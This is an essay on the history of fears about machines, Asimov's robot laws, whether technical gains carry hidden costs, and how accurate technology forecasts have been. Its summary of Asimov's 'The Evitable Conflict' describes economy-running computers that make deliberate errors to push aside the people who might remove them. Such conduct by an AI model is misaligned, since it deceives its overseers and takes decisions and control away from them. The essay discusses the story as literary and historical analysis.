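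One objection to the idea that machines could evolve is that they cannot reproduce. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler has a fictional author reply that red clover cannot reproduce without bumblebees, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The reply shows that something can evolve even if it needs help to reproduce. But people, unlike bumblebees, can decide to stop helping, so the argument also needs Butler's claim that people have become too dependent on machines to refuse to build them. The people of Erewhon did refuse, and destroyed every machine less than 271 years old, a cutoff they reached by compromise. It is hard to tell how far Butler was joking.

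### Did people fear the machines they built?

In *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture*, the literary scholar Kevin LaGrandeur argues that artificial servants so often go wrong because they combine the joy of self-enhancement with the anxiety of self-displacement. Someone who acts through a servant can do more, but more of the action then happens outside that person. On his account, an owner therefore cannot have the joy without some risk of the anxiety.

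The apprentice fits this description. The pestle saves him the walk to the well, but within the hour he can no longer control what is happening to the house. In an earlier article, *Do Medieval and Renaissance Androids Presage the Posthuman?*, LaGrandeur (2010) found that every fictional creator he examined was in danger of losing control. But fiction is a biased sample, because a servant that fetches the water and stops makes a dull story. Writers have a reason to choose trouble whether or not anyone fears losing control. Hephaestus doesn't seem anxious about his creations, perhaps because a god has little to fear from them.

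Barthelmess and Furbach looked instead at the history of the machines. Their examples include Leonardo da Vinci's designs for a mechanical man and a walking lion, and eighteenth-century automata that wrote letters, drew pictures or played music. They found no hint that the inventors feared their machines. They infer that the fear of robots comes from religion and later history, and that robots themselves are no real menace.

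Their evidence is thin. They discuss only a handful of cases, some of which, such as Homer's golden attendants, come from myth. Another, the chess-playing Mechanical Turk of 1770, was a hoax. The genuine automata repeated a fixed performance until the spring ran down, so their builders had nothing to fear, and their calm is weak evidence of how the builder of a more capable machine ought to feel. Literary Hub's *On the Literature of Cyborgs, Robots, and Other Automata* asserts that early automata did terrify the public. The claims about calm builders and a frightened public may both be right, because a device can frighten an audience even if its maker understands it.

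Barthelmess and Furbach give two causes for the fear. The first is a rule against trying to be like God, which they find in all the Abrahamic religions. The Talmudic passage counts against a simple version of this explanation, since it describes making a man as something the righteous can do. The second is the industrial revolution, when English workers smashed weaving machines and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. The industrial revolution came too late to explain the golem of 1674, but it may well explain why Butler and Čapek wrote about whole populations of machines rather than the single household servant of earlier stories.

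### Asimov's laws and how they fail

By the 1930s, robots that destroyed their makers had become a cliché of science fiction. The American writer Isaac Asimov called the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex" and set out to write against it. He thought engineers would build safeguards into a dangerous machine, just as knives have handles and stairs have banisters.

Asimov set out his safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics, in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this First Law. It must also protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Barthelmess and Furbach observe that the laws keep much of the premise of the plots they were meant to replace, because they imply that a robot without them would be dangerous.

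The laws also go wrong in Asimov's own stories. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They will die without it, but the order is casual and does not mention this, so the Second Law, obedience, acts on Speedy only weakly. His makers have strengthened his Third Law, self-protection, because he was expensive, and there is a danger to him near the pool. Self-protection grows stronger as he gets closer to the pool, and the order does not. He advances while the order is stronger and retreats while self-protection is stronger, so he circles the pool at the distance where the two are equal.

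This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat, but nobody chose the setting. Every part of Speedy works as designed, and the designers could have calculated the result if they had thought to combine a weak order with that particular danger. One of the men finally rescues the mission by walking into deadly sunlight where Speedy can see him, because the First Law then outweighs everything else.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the owners are at fault. Robots at a research station keep pulling workers out of radiation that is harmless to people for short periods, so the management orders some robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but allows standing by while they come to harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin sees that this small change, though made for a sensible reason, makes murder possible. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it could catch the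 weight in time, and then decide not to.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), people lose control without any malfunction. The computers that run the world's economy have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They calculate that humanity would suffer if anyone removed them, so they make small deliberate errors that deprive their opponents of jobs and influence. Calvin explains to the world's chief official that people no longer decide their own future, which horrifies him but delights her.

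## Does every technical gain carry a hidden cost?

People in "The Evitable Conflict" get a well-run economy but lose their power to decide. Many nonfiction writers have argued that real technology works in much the same way, and that people give up something for each new power without noticing at the time. This idea, the Promethean bargain, can mean two quite different things.

The strong form of the claim is that every technical gain brings an equal cost, so people end up no better off. The weak form is that most gains bring some unexpected cost, which may be trivial or ruinous. One clear case of a large gain at a small cost would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Several well-known authors have written sentences that sound like the strong form, but on closer reading none of those discussed here held it.

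### Engels and the revenge of nature

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, wrote in an unfinished 1876 essay in *Dialectics of Nature* that people should not flatter themselves over their conquest of nature, because "each such conquest takes its revenge on us". In the next sentence he added that a conquest first has the effects people counted on, and then has unforeseen effects that "only too often" cancel them out. So Engels thought that every conquest has harmful effects people don't foresee, but that some of the gain may survive them.

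His best examples are about forests. Farmers in Mesopotamia, Greece and Asia Minor cleared trees to make fields, and without the trees the land could no longer hold its moisture. Italians in the Alps used up the pines on the southern slopes without suspecting that this would damage their dairy industry, dry up their springs for most of the year and send worse floods onto the plains in the rainy season.

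Another of Engels's examples was wrong. Like many doctors at the time, he believed that the potato had spread scrofula, a tuberculosis of the neck glands. According to an editor's note to his text, scrofula affects badly fed people, including those who live mainly on potatoes, but there is no real evidence that potatoes cause it. A list of technology's hidden costs can therefore include harms that the technology did not cause.

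Engels did not consider nature's revenge permanent. He thought science was teaching people to foresee the remote effects of their work, but that controlling those effects would take a social revolution, because a manufacturer looks no further than the profit on a sale. He gave the example of Spanish planters in Cuba, who burned forests on the hillsides and used the ash to fertilise one generation of very profitable coffee trees. Rain then washed the soil off the rock. Engels suggests that the planters didn't care, and if so, better foresight would not have saved the soil.

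### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described nuclear power as a "Faustian bargain" between nuclear engineers and society. Nuclear Green (2010), a pro-nuclear blog, quotes the passage at length. The engineers offer almost unlimited energy from breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. In return, society must watch over the reactors and their waste without a lapse, and maintain the institutions that do so for far longer than it is used to.

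This drawback is known in advance. Faust knows what the devil wants when he signs the contract, and Weinberg announced the terms of his bargain before most of the reactors were built. This makes his bargain unlike the Promethean one and closer to a doctor's decision to prescribe a drug knowing that it will cause nausea.

Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, also quantified the risk of nuclear meltdowns. He used an estimate that each reactor had a 5 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown per year. With 100 reactors, that means one meltdown every 200 years on average, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, it means one every two years, which he thought was probably too many. To get back to one every 200 years, engineers would have to make each reactor a hundred times safer. Weinberg expected them to keep improving the reactors, but he also wanted lasting institutions like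 those that have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years.

Weinberg's general view was the weak form. He wrote that technological fixes and social reforms are both likely to cause unforeseen harm. The American interstate highways, for example, had done much to run down the country's big cities. People then repair the damage with another fix, which causes further trouble, producing what he called a "band-aid society". But he was not against technology. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Technological Fix*, quotes him arguing that social fixes have gone wrong more often than technological ones. Weinberg wanted society to accept the nuclear bargain, although he lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973 for publicly criticising reactor safety.

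Nuclear Green argues that the bargain can be avoided. Weinberg's own laboratory had developed a reactor that could destroy the longest-lived parts of the waste and that uses molten salt, which does not burn. If that is right, the hazards come from particular reactor designs and not from nuclear energy itself. Weinberg was less sure. Years after that work, he still said that a large reactor would contain as much radioactivity in 500 years as it did then, and that people would never be finished with the problem of safety.

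In *The Faustian Bargain* (1973), the economist Allen Kneese argued that benefit-cost analysis, his own speciality, could not determine whether nuclear energy was worth its burdens, because the question is ultimately ethical. His argument also weakens the strong form of the bargain, which holds that every technical gain brings an equal harm. Calling them equal requires a unit that measures both, and nobody has one for comparing cheap electricity with a thousand years of guarding nuclear waste.

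### Postman's price

Neil Postman, an American critic of television and computers, came closer to the strong form. In *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, Postman (1998) said, "For every advantage a new technology offers, there is always a corresponding disadvantage." But he added that the disadvantage may be larger or smaller than the advantage. In a 1990 speech excerpted by Elon University, he had also said that technology gives and takes away "not always in equal measure".

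He did think that a technology's harms grow with its benefits: "the greater the technology, the greater the price". This is doubtful, because the size of the benefit was a poor guide to the harm for both leaded petrol and the smallpox vaccine. Lead in petrol had the modest benefit of stopping engines from knocking, but it was highly toxic. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught its severe form, while the vaccine killed roughly one or two in every million people vaccinated for the first time.

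Many of Postman's examples are hard to test. He said the printing press gave the West modern prose but turned poetry into an elite pursuit. Even if that is true, a reader who loves novels and one who loves ballads will disagree about whether it was a good exchange.

Postman's point about who is harmed is stronger. The word "price" implies that whoever gets the goods also pays for them, but new technologies often benefit some people and harm others. He said computers helped banks, airlines and tax offices, while bakers and bricklayers got junk mail and lost some privacy. He compared teachers who welcome television to a blacksmith who praises the motor car and expects it to bring him business.

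### Tenner's revenge effects

The historian Edward Tenner made a narrower claim in *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). He described what he called revenge effects, which work against the purpose for which people adopted a technology. Chemotherapy has a revenge effect if it gives the patient a new and equally deadly cancer. Hair loss is an ordinary side effect, because it doesn't work against the purpose of treating the cancer.

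Tenner sorted revenge effects into five kinds. A rearranging effect moves a problem elsewhere. Air conditioning in an underground train, for example, cools the passengers but heats the people on the platform. In a repeating effect, people do a task more often because it has become easier, as when a family with a washing machine washes shirts after one wearing. A recomplicating effect makes a simplified task complicated again. Push-button telephones made dialling faster, but companies then had callers key in account numbers and work through menus.

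A regenerating effect brings back a problem that a technology seemed to have solved. A pesticide may kill a pest's natural enemies along with the pest, which then returns in greater numbers. A recongesting effect fills the space a technology had opened, as when a new motorway attracts drivers who used to stay at home to avoid traffic jams.

Tenner also described "reverse revenge effects", in which a technology has unplanned benefits, so he too holds the weak form. His examples show that revenge effects happen in many fields, but not how common they are, because he went looking for them, much as storytellers choose to write about servants that go wrong.

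### Jevons and the rebound effect

One kind of revenge effect, which economists call the rebound effect, is easier to measure because the gain and the loss come in the same unit. When a machine uses less fuel, running it costs less, so people tend to run it more.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal sooner, although some of his contemporaries hoped they would make it last longer. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount, yet between 1830 and 1863 their total coal use had grown tenfold. For both figures to be right, they must have been making about thirty times as much iron.

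The figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because railways and shipyards were buying more iron in those years and would have bought some of the extra even at the old price. To measure the rebound, one has to compare what people did with what they would have done without the improvement.

Suppose that a woman drives 10,000 km a year in a car that uses 8 litres of fuel per 100 km, or 800 litres in total. She replaces it with a car that uses 4 litres per 100 km. If she drove no further, she would use 400 litres and save 400. But each kilometre now costs half as much, so she drives 12,000 km and uses 480 litres. She has saved 320 litres instead of 400, and the rebound is the share of the expected saving that she lost:

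rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving) = 1 − (320 ÷ 400) = 20%

Her fuel use would rise above the old 800 litres only if she drove more than 20,000 km a year. Economists call a rebound of over 100 per cent "backfire". At exactly 100 per cent, the extra driving would cancel the whole saving, as it would under the strong form of the bargain.

Measured rebounds for cars are usually well below that. Dimitropoulos, Oueslati and Sintek (2018) combined many studies of road transport and found an average rebound of 10 to 12 per cent in the short run and 26 to 29 per cent in the long run, when people have had time to change their cars, jobs or homes. The results vary a good deal between places. Frondel, Peters and Vance (2008) found a rebound of 57 to 67 per cent among German households. Many studies estimate the rebound from changes in fuel prices, assuming that drivers respond to a cheaper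 kilometre in the same way whether the saving comes from cheaper petrol or a more efficient engine.

These figures count only the extra driving. The woman may also spend the money she saved on a flight, and industries that can do more with each unit of energy may grow and use more of it. Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that such effects together may cancel more than half of the expected saving. Their conclusion is less certain than the figures for cars, because the estimates depend heavily on economic models and the studies used very different methods. Backfire is more plausible for something like the steam engine, which could spread to many industries, than for a family car, whose owner has limited time to drive.

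The strong form therefore does poorly where it is easiest to check. The rebound usually offsets only part of the gain, and how much depends on the technology and its users. The offset part also has some value, since the woman presumably wanted to drive the extra 2,000 km, but a government that was counting on the full fuel saving will still fall short.

### Mokyr on repair, and benefits nobody planned

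The economic historian Joel Mokyr accepts Tenner's examples but draws a more hopeful conclusion. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, he explains that many inventions work before anyone understands why, so surprises are likely. He thinks most surprises are probably bad. But people can learn what went wrong and repair it, which in his view makes them unlike the sorcerer's apprentice.

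Mokyr does not claim that repairs happen by themselves. A factory that pollutes a river has little reason to pay for a remedy when the harm falls on thousands of other people, so a regulator or a court usually has to force it to act, and taxpayers and consumers often end up paying. A repair may also have unexpected effects, as when insects and bacteria become resistant to the poisons people use against them. Repairing harms that affect the whole planet requires countries to cooperate. He still believes that repair has worked "more often than not", although he gives no count.

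One of his examples is the Haber-Bosch process of 1912, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. By 2000, he writes, it supplied half of the nutrients in the world's crops. Farmers also spread the fertiliser carelessly, and the nitrogen that ran off their fields fed huge growths of algae and left "dead zones" in coastal waters. The harm is serious, but much of it came from careless spreading, and that part was avoidable if farmers can grow the same food with less waste. Harm is also avoidable where a substitute does the same job without it, as substitutes for the CFC gases in spray cans later did.

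Technologies can also have unexpected benefits. Aspirin went on sale as a painkiller in 1899, and doctors found many decades later that it lowers the risk of a second heart attack. Laws can have them too. The United States lowered its speed limit to 55 miles per hour in the 1970s to save oil, and Weinberg estimated that this probably also saved 10,000 lives a year. Good surprises get less attention than bad ones, perhaps because nobody needs to investigate them or pay compensation.

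The net benefit of all technology would be very hard to calculate. Mokyr points out that the usual figures for productivity growth are too high if they ignore damage that nobody paid for, because they treat clean air or water as a free input. This is a good reason to distrust the most optimistic estimates, but it doesn't show that the damage is as large as the gains.

### Hirschman and the argument from perversity

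The economist Albert Hirschman gave a different reason for caution in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He studied two centuries of arguments against political reform and found that opponents kept using the same few. One, which he called the perversity thesis, is that an attempt to improve something will make it worse. Opponents used it against the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and help for the poor. Hirschman agreed that perverse effects sometimes occur, but he thought people claimed them far more often than the evidence justified, partly because the argument is neat and resembles the old story of pride and punishment.

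Another move is the futility thesis, the claim that a reform will change nothing important. The strong form of the bargain is a futility argument, since a gain with an equal loss leaves people where they started. Critics of technology sometimes make two incompatible complaints, that an invention has achieved nothing and that it has ruined everything.

Hirschman was writing about politics, but his warning also applies to arguments about technology, including those made by its defenders. To show that social fixes go wrong, Weinberg pointed to the suffering that followed Marxism, which is the traditional use of the perversity thesis. A familiar argument can still be right, but judging it requires evidence from the specific case, such as how many litres of fuel drivers saved.

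Only the weak form of the claim, that most technical gains have unexpected drawbacks, withstands these objections. Even that is a judgement, because nobody has taken a random sample of inventions, including the dull and forgotten ones, and counted how many had such drawbacks.

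## How far can the consequences of an invention be foreseen?

Even if most inventions have drawbacks that surprised people, those drawbacks might have been foreseeable. Merton's 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", gives ordinary reasons why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions. The philosopher Karl Popper later argued that some events are impossible to predict. Neither measured how often forecasts fail, but other researchers have since compared old technology forecasts with what happened.

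### Merton's five sources

Merton's five sources of unanticipated consequences are ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change what people do.

Ignorance of the relevant science can keep people from foreseeing an invention's consequences. Around 1930, chemists developed CFC gases as refrigerants that would neither burn nor poison anyone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in print that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Scientists had barely begun to work out the chemistry of ozone in 1930, so this harm may well have been unforeseeable.

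In cases of error, people have the knowledge but reason badly from it, often because they assume that what worked before will work again. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made its deck lighter and narrower than those of earlier suspension bridges, continuing a trend that had served engineers well. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke up. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so the danger was foreseeable.

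People may also want an immediate result so much that they never consider the later ones. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". The Cuban planters in Engels's essay, who burned hillside forests to grow one generation of coffee trees, are an example if they never considered what the fires would do to the soil, but not if they knew and didn't care.

Basic values have a similar effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way regardless of the consequences. Merton took his example from the sociologist Max Weber. Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty grew rich, and their wealth then tempted people to live less frugally. A scientist who believes that all knowledge should be public may likewise publish a discovery without asking who will use it.

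Merton's last source of unforeseen consequences is the prediction that changes its own outcome. Karl Marx predicted that workers would become poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Merton thought this prediction had encouraged workers to form unions and so slowed the process. Warnings about the "millennium bug" may be a technological case. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though people still argue about how much the repairs prevented.

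More research can reduce ignorance and correct some errors. It does little for people who aren't looking for later effects or who think it would be wrong to act differently. A warning may also turn out false because people heeded it, so accuracy is an imperfect test of a forecast. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) accordingly treats accuracy as desirable but not always necessary for a forecast to succeed.

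### Popper's argument

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that history follows laws that allow people to predict its course. Its main steps are these:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
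3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Karl Popper argued that no one can fully predict a discovery, because stating what people will discover would mean already knowing it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with the wheel. Someone in the Stone Age who predicts that people will invent the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. Popper also argued more formally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

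Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. Economists can still predict what will happen to the price of bread if the harvest fails. The argument also leaves open whether people can predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing how the improvement will come about. An engineer in 1970 could reasonably expect transistors to get cheaper even though she could not describe the factories of 1990.

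Popper's argument also does not apply to effects that follow from what people already know. Neither the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge nor the traffic jams caused by cars depended on later scientific discoveries. Popper identified a real limit on prediction, but his reasoning cannot establish how much of an invention's future is unpredictable for this reason.

### Anders and Arendt on the atomic age

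The German philosopher Günther Anders thought that people could have all the necessary knowledge and still fail to grasp what they were doing. In *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956), he described the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine of its effects. He contrasted utopians, who cannot make the things they imagine, with modern people, who are "unable to imagine the things we make".

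Günther Anders's main example was the atomic bomb. An aircrew can kill a hundred thousand people in one flight, but nobody can picture that many deaths or grieve for each of them. In 1961 Anders published his correspondence with Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane ahead of the attack on Hiroshima. In it Anders urged people to stretch their imagination and feelings until they could grasp the enormity of what they do, and only then to accept or reject it.

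The bomb's designers expected an enormous explosion. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a group of scientists in Chicago, warned the American government that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race. By the definitions used here, then, the bomb was not simply a failure of prediction. Anders could answer that officials understood such warnings intellectually but did not feel how serious they were. That is plausible but hard to test, because an official who fully felt this might still have thought the attack justified.

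People can also allow for effects they cannot imagine. An engineer designing a dam's spillway can calculate the largest flood the dam must survive without picturing every household downstream. But the calculation does not guarantee that anyone will pay for the spillway, and a lack of imagination may do more harm to that decision than to the design.

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher once married to Anders, gave a different reason for uncertainty. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished making a thing from acting among people. A carpenter knows when a table is finished and can break it up if it is bad, but someone who acts among other people starts a chain of responses that she can neither predict nor undo. Arendt thought that modern scientists had begun to act on nature in this way by starting processes that would not otherwise occur on earth, such as the splitting of atoms.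 People can reduce the uncertainty of action by making promises, and they can forgive one another for what they cannot undo, but neither remedy works on nature. Hans Jonas later based an ethics of responsibility on a related worry.

Nuclear fission is an odd example of an uncertain process, because physicists can predict much of it very well. They know that half of any stock of plutonium-239 will decay in about 24,000 years, though they cannot predict who will guard it for that long. Living things fit her description better, and releasing them doesn't require modern science. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and their descendants overran much of Australia.

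### Scoring old forecasts

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The best-known test of technology forecasts uses this list. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge it. Each expert scored every forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

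About 45 per cent of the forecasts were accurate by that rule. The ones the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest rated. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but in every other field the share was below about half.

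Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers a kinder reading, in which they meant only that each item had a good chance of happening. He rejects it because they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds as high as five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent. They must therefore have thought the items on the main list more likely still.

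Muehlhauser also notes that it is hard to say whether 45 per cent is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 items. Many of the forecasts were vague, and the book says it is not meant to predict anything in particular.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a stricter rule to forecasts from many sources. Each forecast had to name the year of an event, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of that year. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did, even though the rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin in years.

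Fye and colleagues tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time span made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so a planner could not correct them by adding a few years.

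Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found much greater accuracy. They took 81 statements about land warfare around 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Statements about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

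### Why the hit rates differ so much

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a working system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. If a writer in 1996 had predicted a robot scout for 2020 and an army had fielded one in 2008, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. The same forecast would fail under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, because the robot would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027.

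Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge. Where a writer had said that something was possible if research went well, they changed this to a plain claim that it would exist. Their list includes a forecast that electromagnetic guns would work on an aircraft by 2020 and another that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, as well as a similar pair about laser weapons. A forecast and its opposite average about half marks whatever happens, which may help explain why the category containing both pairs had the lowest average, 0.50.

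A more serious problem, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count the technologies that nobody predicted. A forecaster who named ten devices in 1995, all of which appeared, would score 100 per cent even if she missed the one that changed how armies fight. Most research of this kind has the same gap, and the missed technologies are the ones that matter most to anyone worried about unforeseen consequences.

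The choice of judge may matter too. The futurist's blog Hinesight compares Albright's result with two sets of forecasts scored by the forecasters themselves. The blogger and his colleagues rated theirs about 67 per cent accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his. The forecasts were different, so this isn't a fair test of self-scoring, but independent judges seem safer. They also need something definite to judge. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that a follow-up to the work by Fye and colleagues for the US defence department warned against forecasts without dates, measures or events that anyone can check.

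### Forecasting a cost trend

Forecasts of cost are easier to score because a price is a number. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a very simple method on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer. They assumed that the cost of each one changes according to

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is its average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. Without the shocks, the cost would fall by the same percentage every year, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's fall starts from the higher cost.

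A forecast made *τ* years ahead can go wrong because *τ* new shocks will have accumulated by then. It can also go wrong because the forecaster had to estimate *μ* from a limited number of past yearly changes, *m*. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

For a forecast based on five past changes, this comes to 1.2 at one year ahead, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. With 33 past changes, the twenty-year figure drops to about 32, so a long record helps most with distant forecasts.

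Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from various dates in the past, using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost at each date. They forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with real costs. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched the errors once Farmer and Lafond allowed the shocks in neighbouring years to resemble each other. They could therefore estimate in advance how wrong their forecasts were likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener could not.

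A forecast for solar panels shows how precisely a past trend can predict future prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and their price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If the trend continued, the price in 2030 would be about 15 cents per watt in 2013 money. Putting the forecast's figures into its formula gives a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. This range is wide, with the top more than fifty times the bottom, but the forecast implies only about a 5 per cent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

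The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond chose technologies using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including American nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Their result therefore applies best to technologies that have already been improving steadily. Experts, however, did badly on American nuclear power, underestimating its costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

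Another common method uses Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with forecasts from Moore's law and found that the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A planner who checks one forecast against the other will therefore often fail to notice the error.

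### Trends are easier to forecast than uses

A forecast of solar panel prices does not show who will buy the panels or what will happen to coal towns. Inventors may not know the main use of their own devices either. In 1878, Thomas Edison listed ten uses for his new phonograph, including recorded books for blind people. He put dictating letters first and music fourth, and did not foresee that music would be the use that created an industry.

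Some of Kahn and Wiener's failed predictions have the same cause. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay pointed out that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but people did not want them. Many shoppers have since accepted self-service checkouts, so even Kay's judgement, made with 31 years of hindsight, has dated a little.

Albright attributes the success of the computer forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. Computers were becoming more capable and cheaper, and lower prices let more people experiment with them, which kept the trend going. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from their data. These forecasts may have done better simply because computing improved steadily for an unusually long time.

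Even when a technical trend is clear, its effects depend on how people respond. A forecaster might correctly predict how much fuel cars will need per kilometre in ten years, but she would still have to estimate how much more people will drive if each kilometre costs less. Estimates of this rebound effect vary widely. Predicting what cheaper driving will do to town centres or family life is harder still, because the forecaster may not even know what to measure.

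The record therefore supports distinguishing forecasts of a quantity with a long, steady history from forecasts of what people will do with the result, though the evidence about the second kind is thinner. Researchers who scored past forecasts mostly checked whether a device existed or an event happened, and they had to set aside forecasts too vague to score. Forecasts of social effects are often that vague, so their success rate is largely unknown, though it is probably lower.

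### How forecasts about AI have fared

Early AI researchers overestimated how quickly the field would progress. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress, at least as measured by AI systems' test scores.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters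 had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other AI tests, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual outcomes and the experts 24.6 per cent.

The same improvement in language models probably lay behind all four results, so they are not independent mistakes. The tournament's forecasters also erred in the other direction, overestimating progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median estimate was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

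Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. They might have done worse on questions with more surprises.

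More recent surveys show that experts kept underestimating AI test scores after these misses. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published in February 2026, reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The panel's median forecast was that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

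This result complicates the distinction between trends and uses. AI test scores are as easy to measure as the price of a solar panel, yet experts' forecasts of them were badly wrong. One likely reason is that many AI tests are only a few years old, so forecasters have little history to extrapolate from. Progress can also speed up, and a model fitted to a slower period will then underestimate it.

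The panel's next forecasts can be checked at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts for a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert and records the length of task that an AI system completes 80 per cent of the time. The best figure at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of the year were all between 3 and 4 hours.

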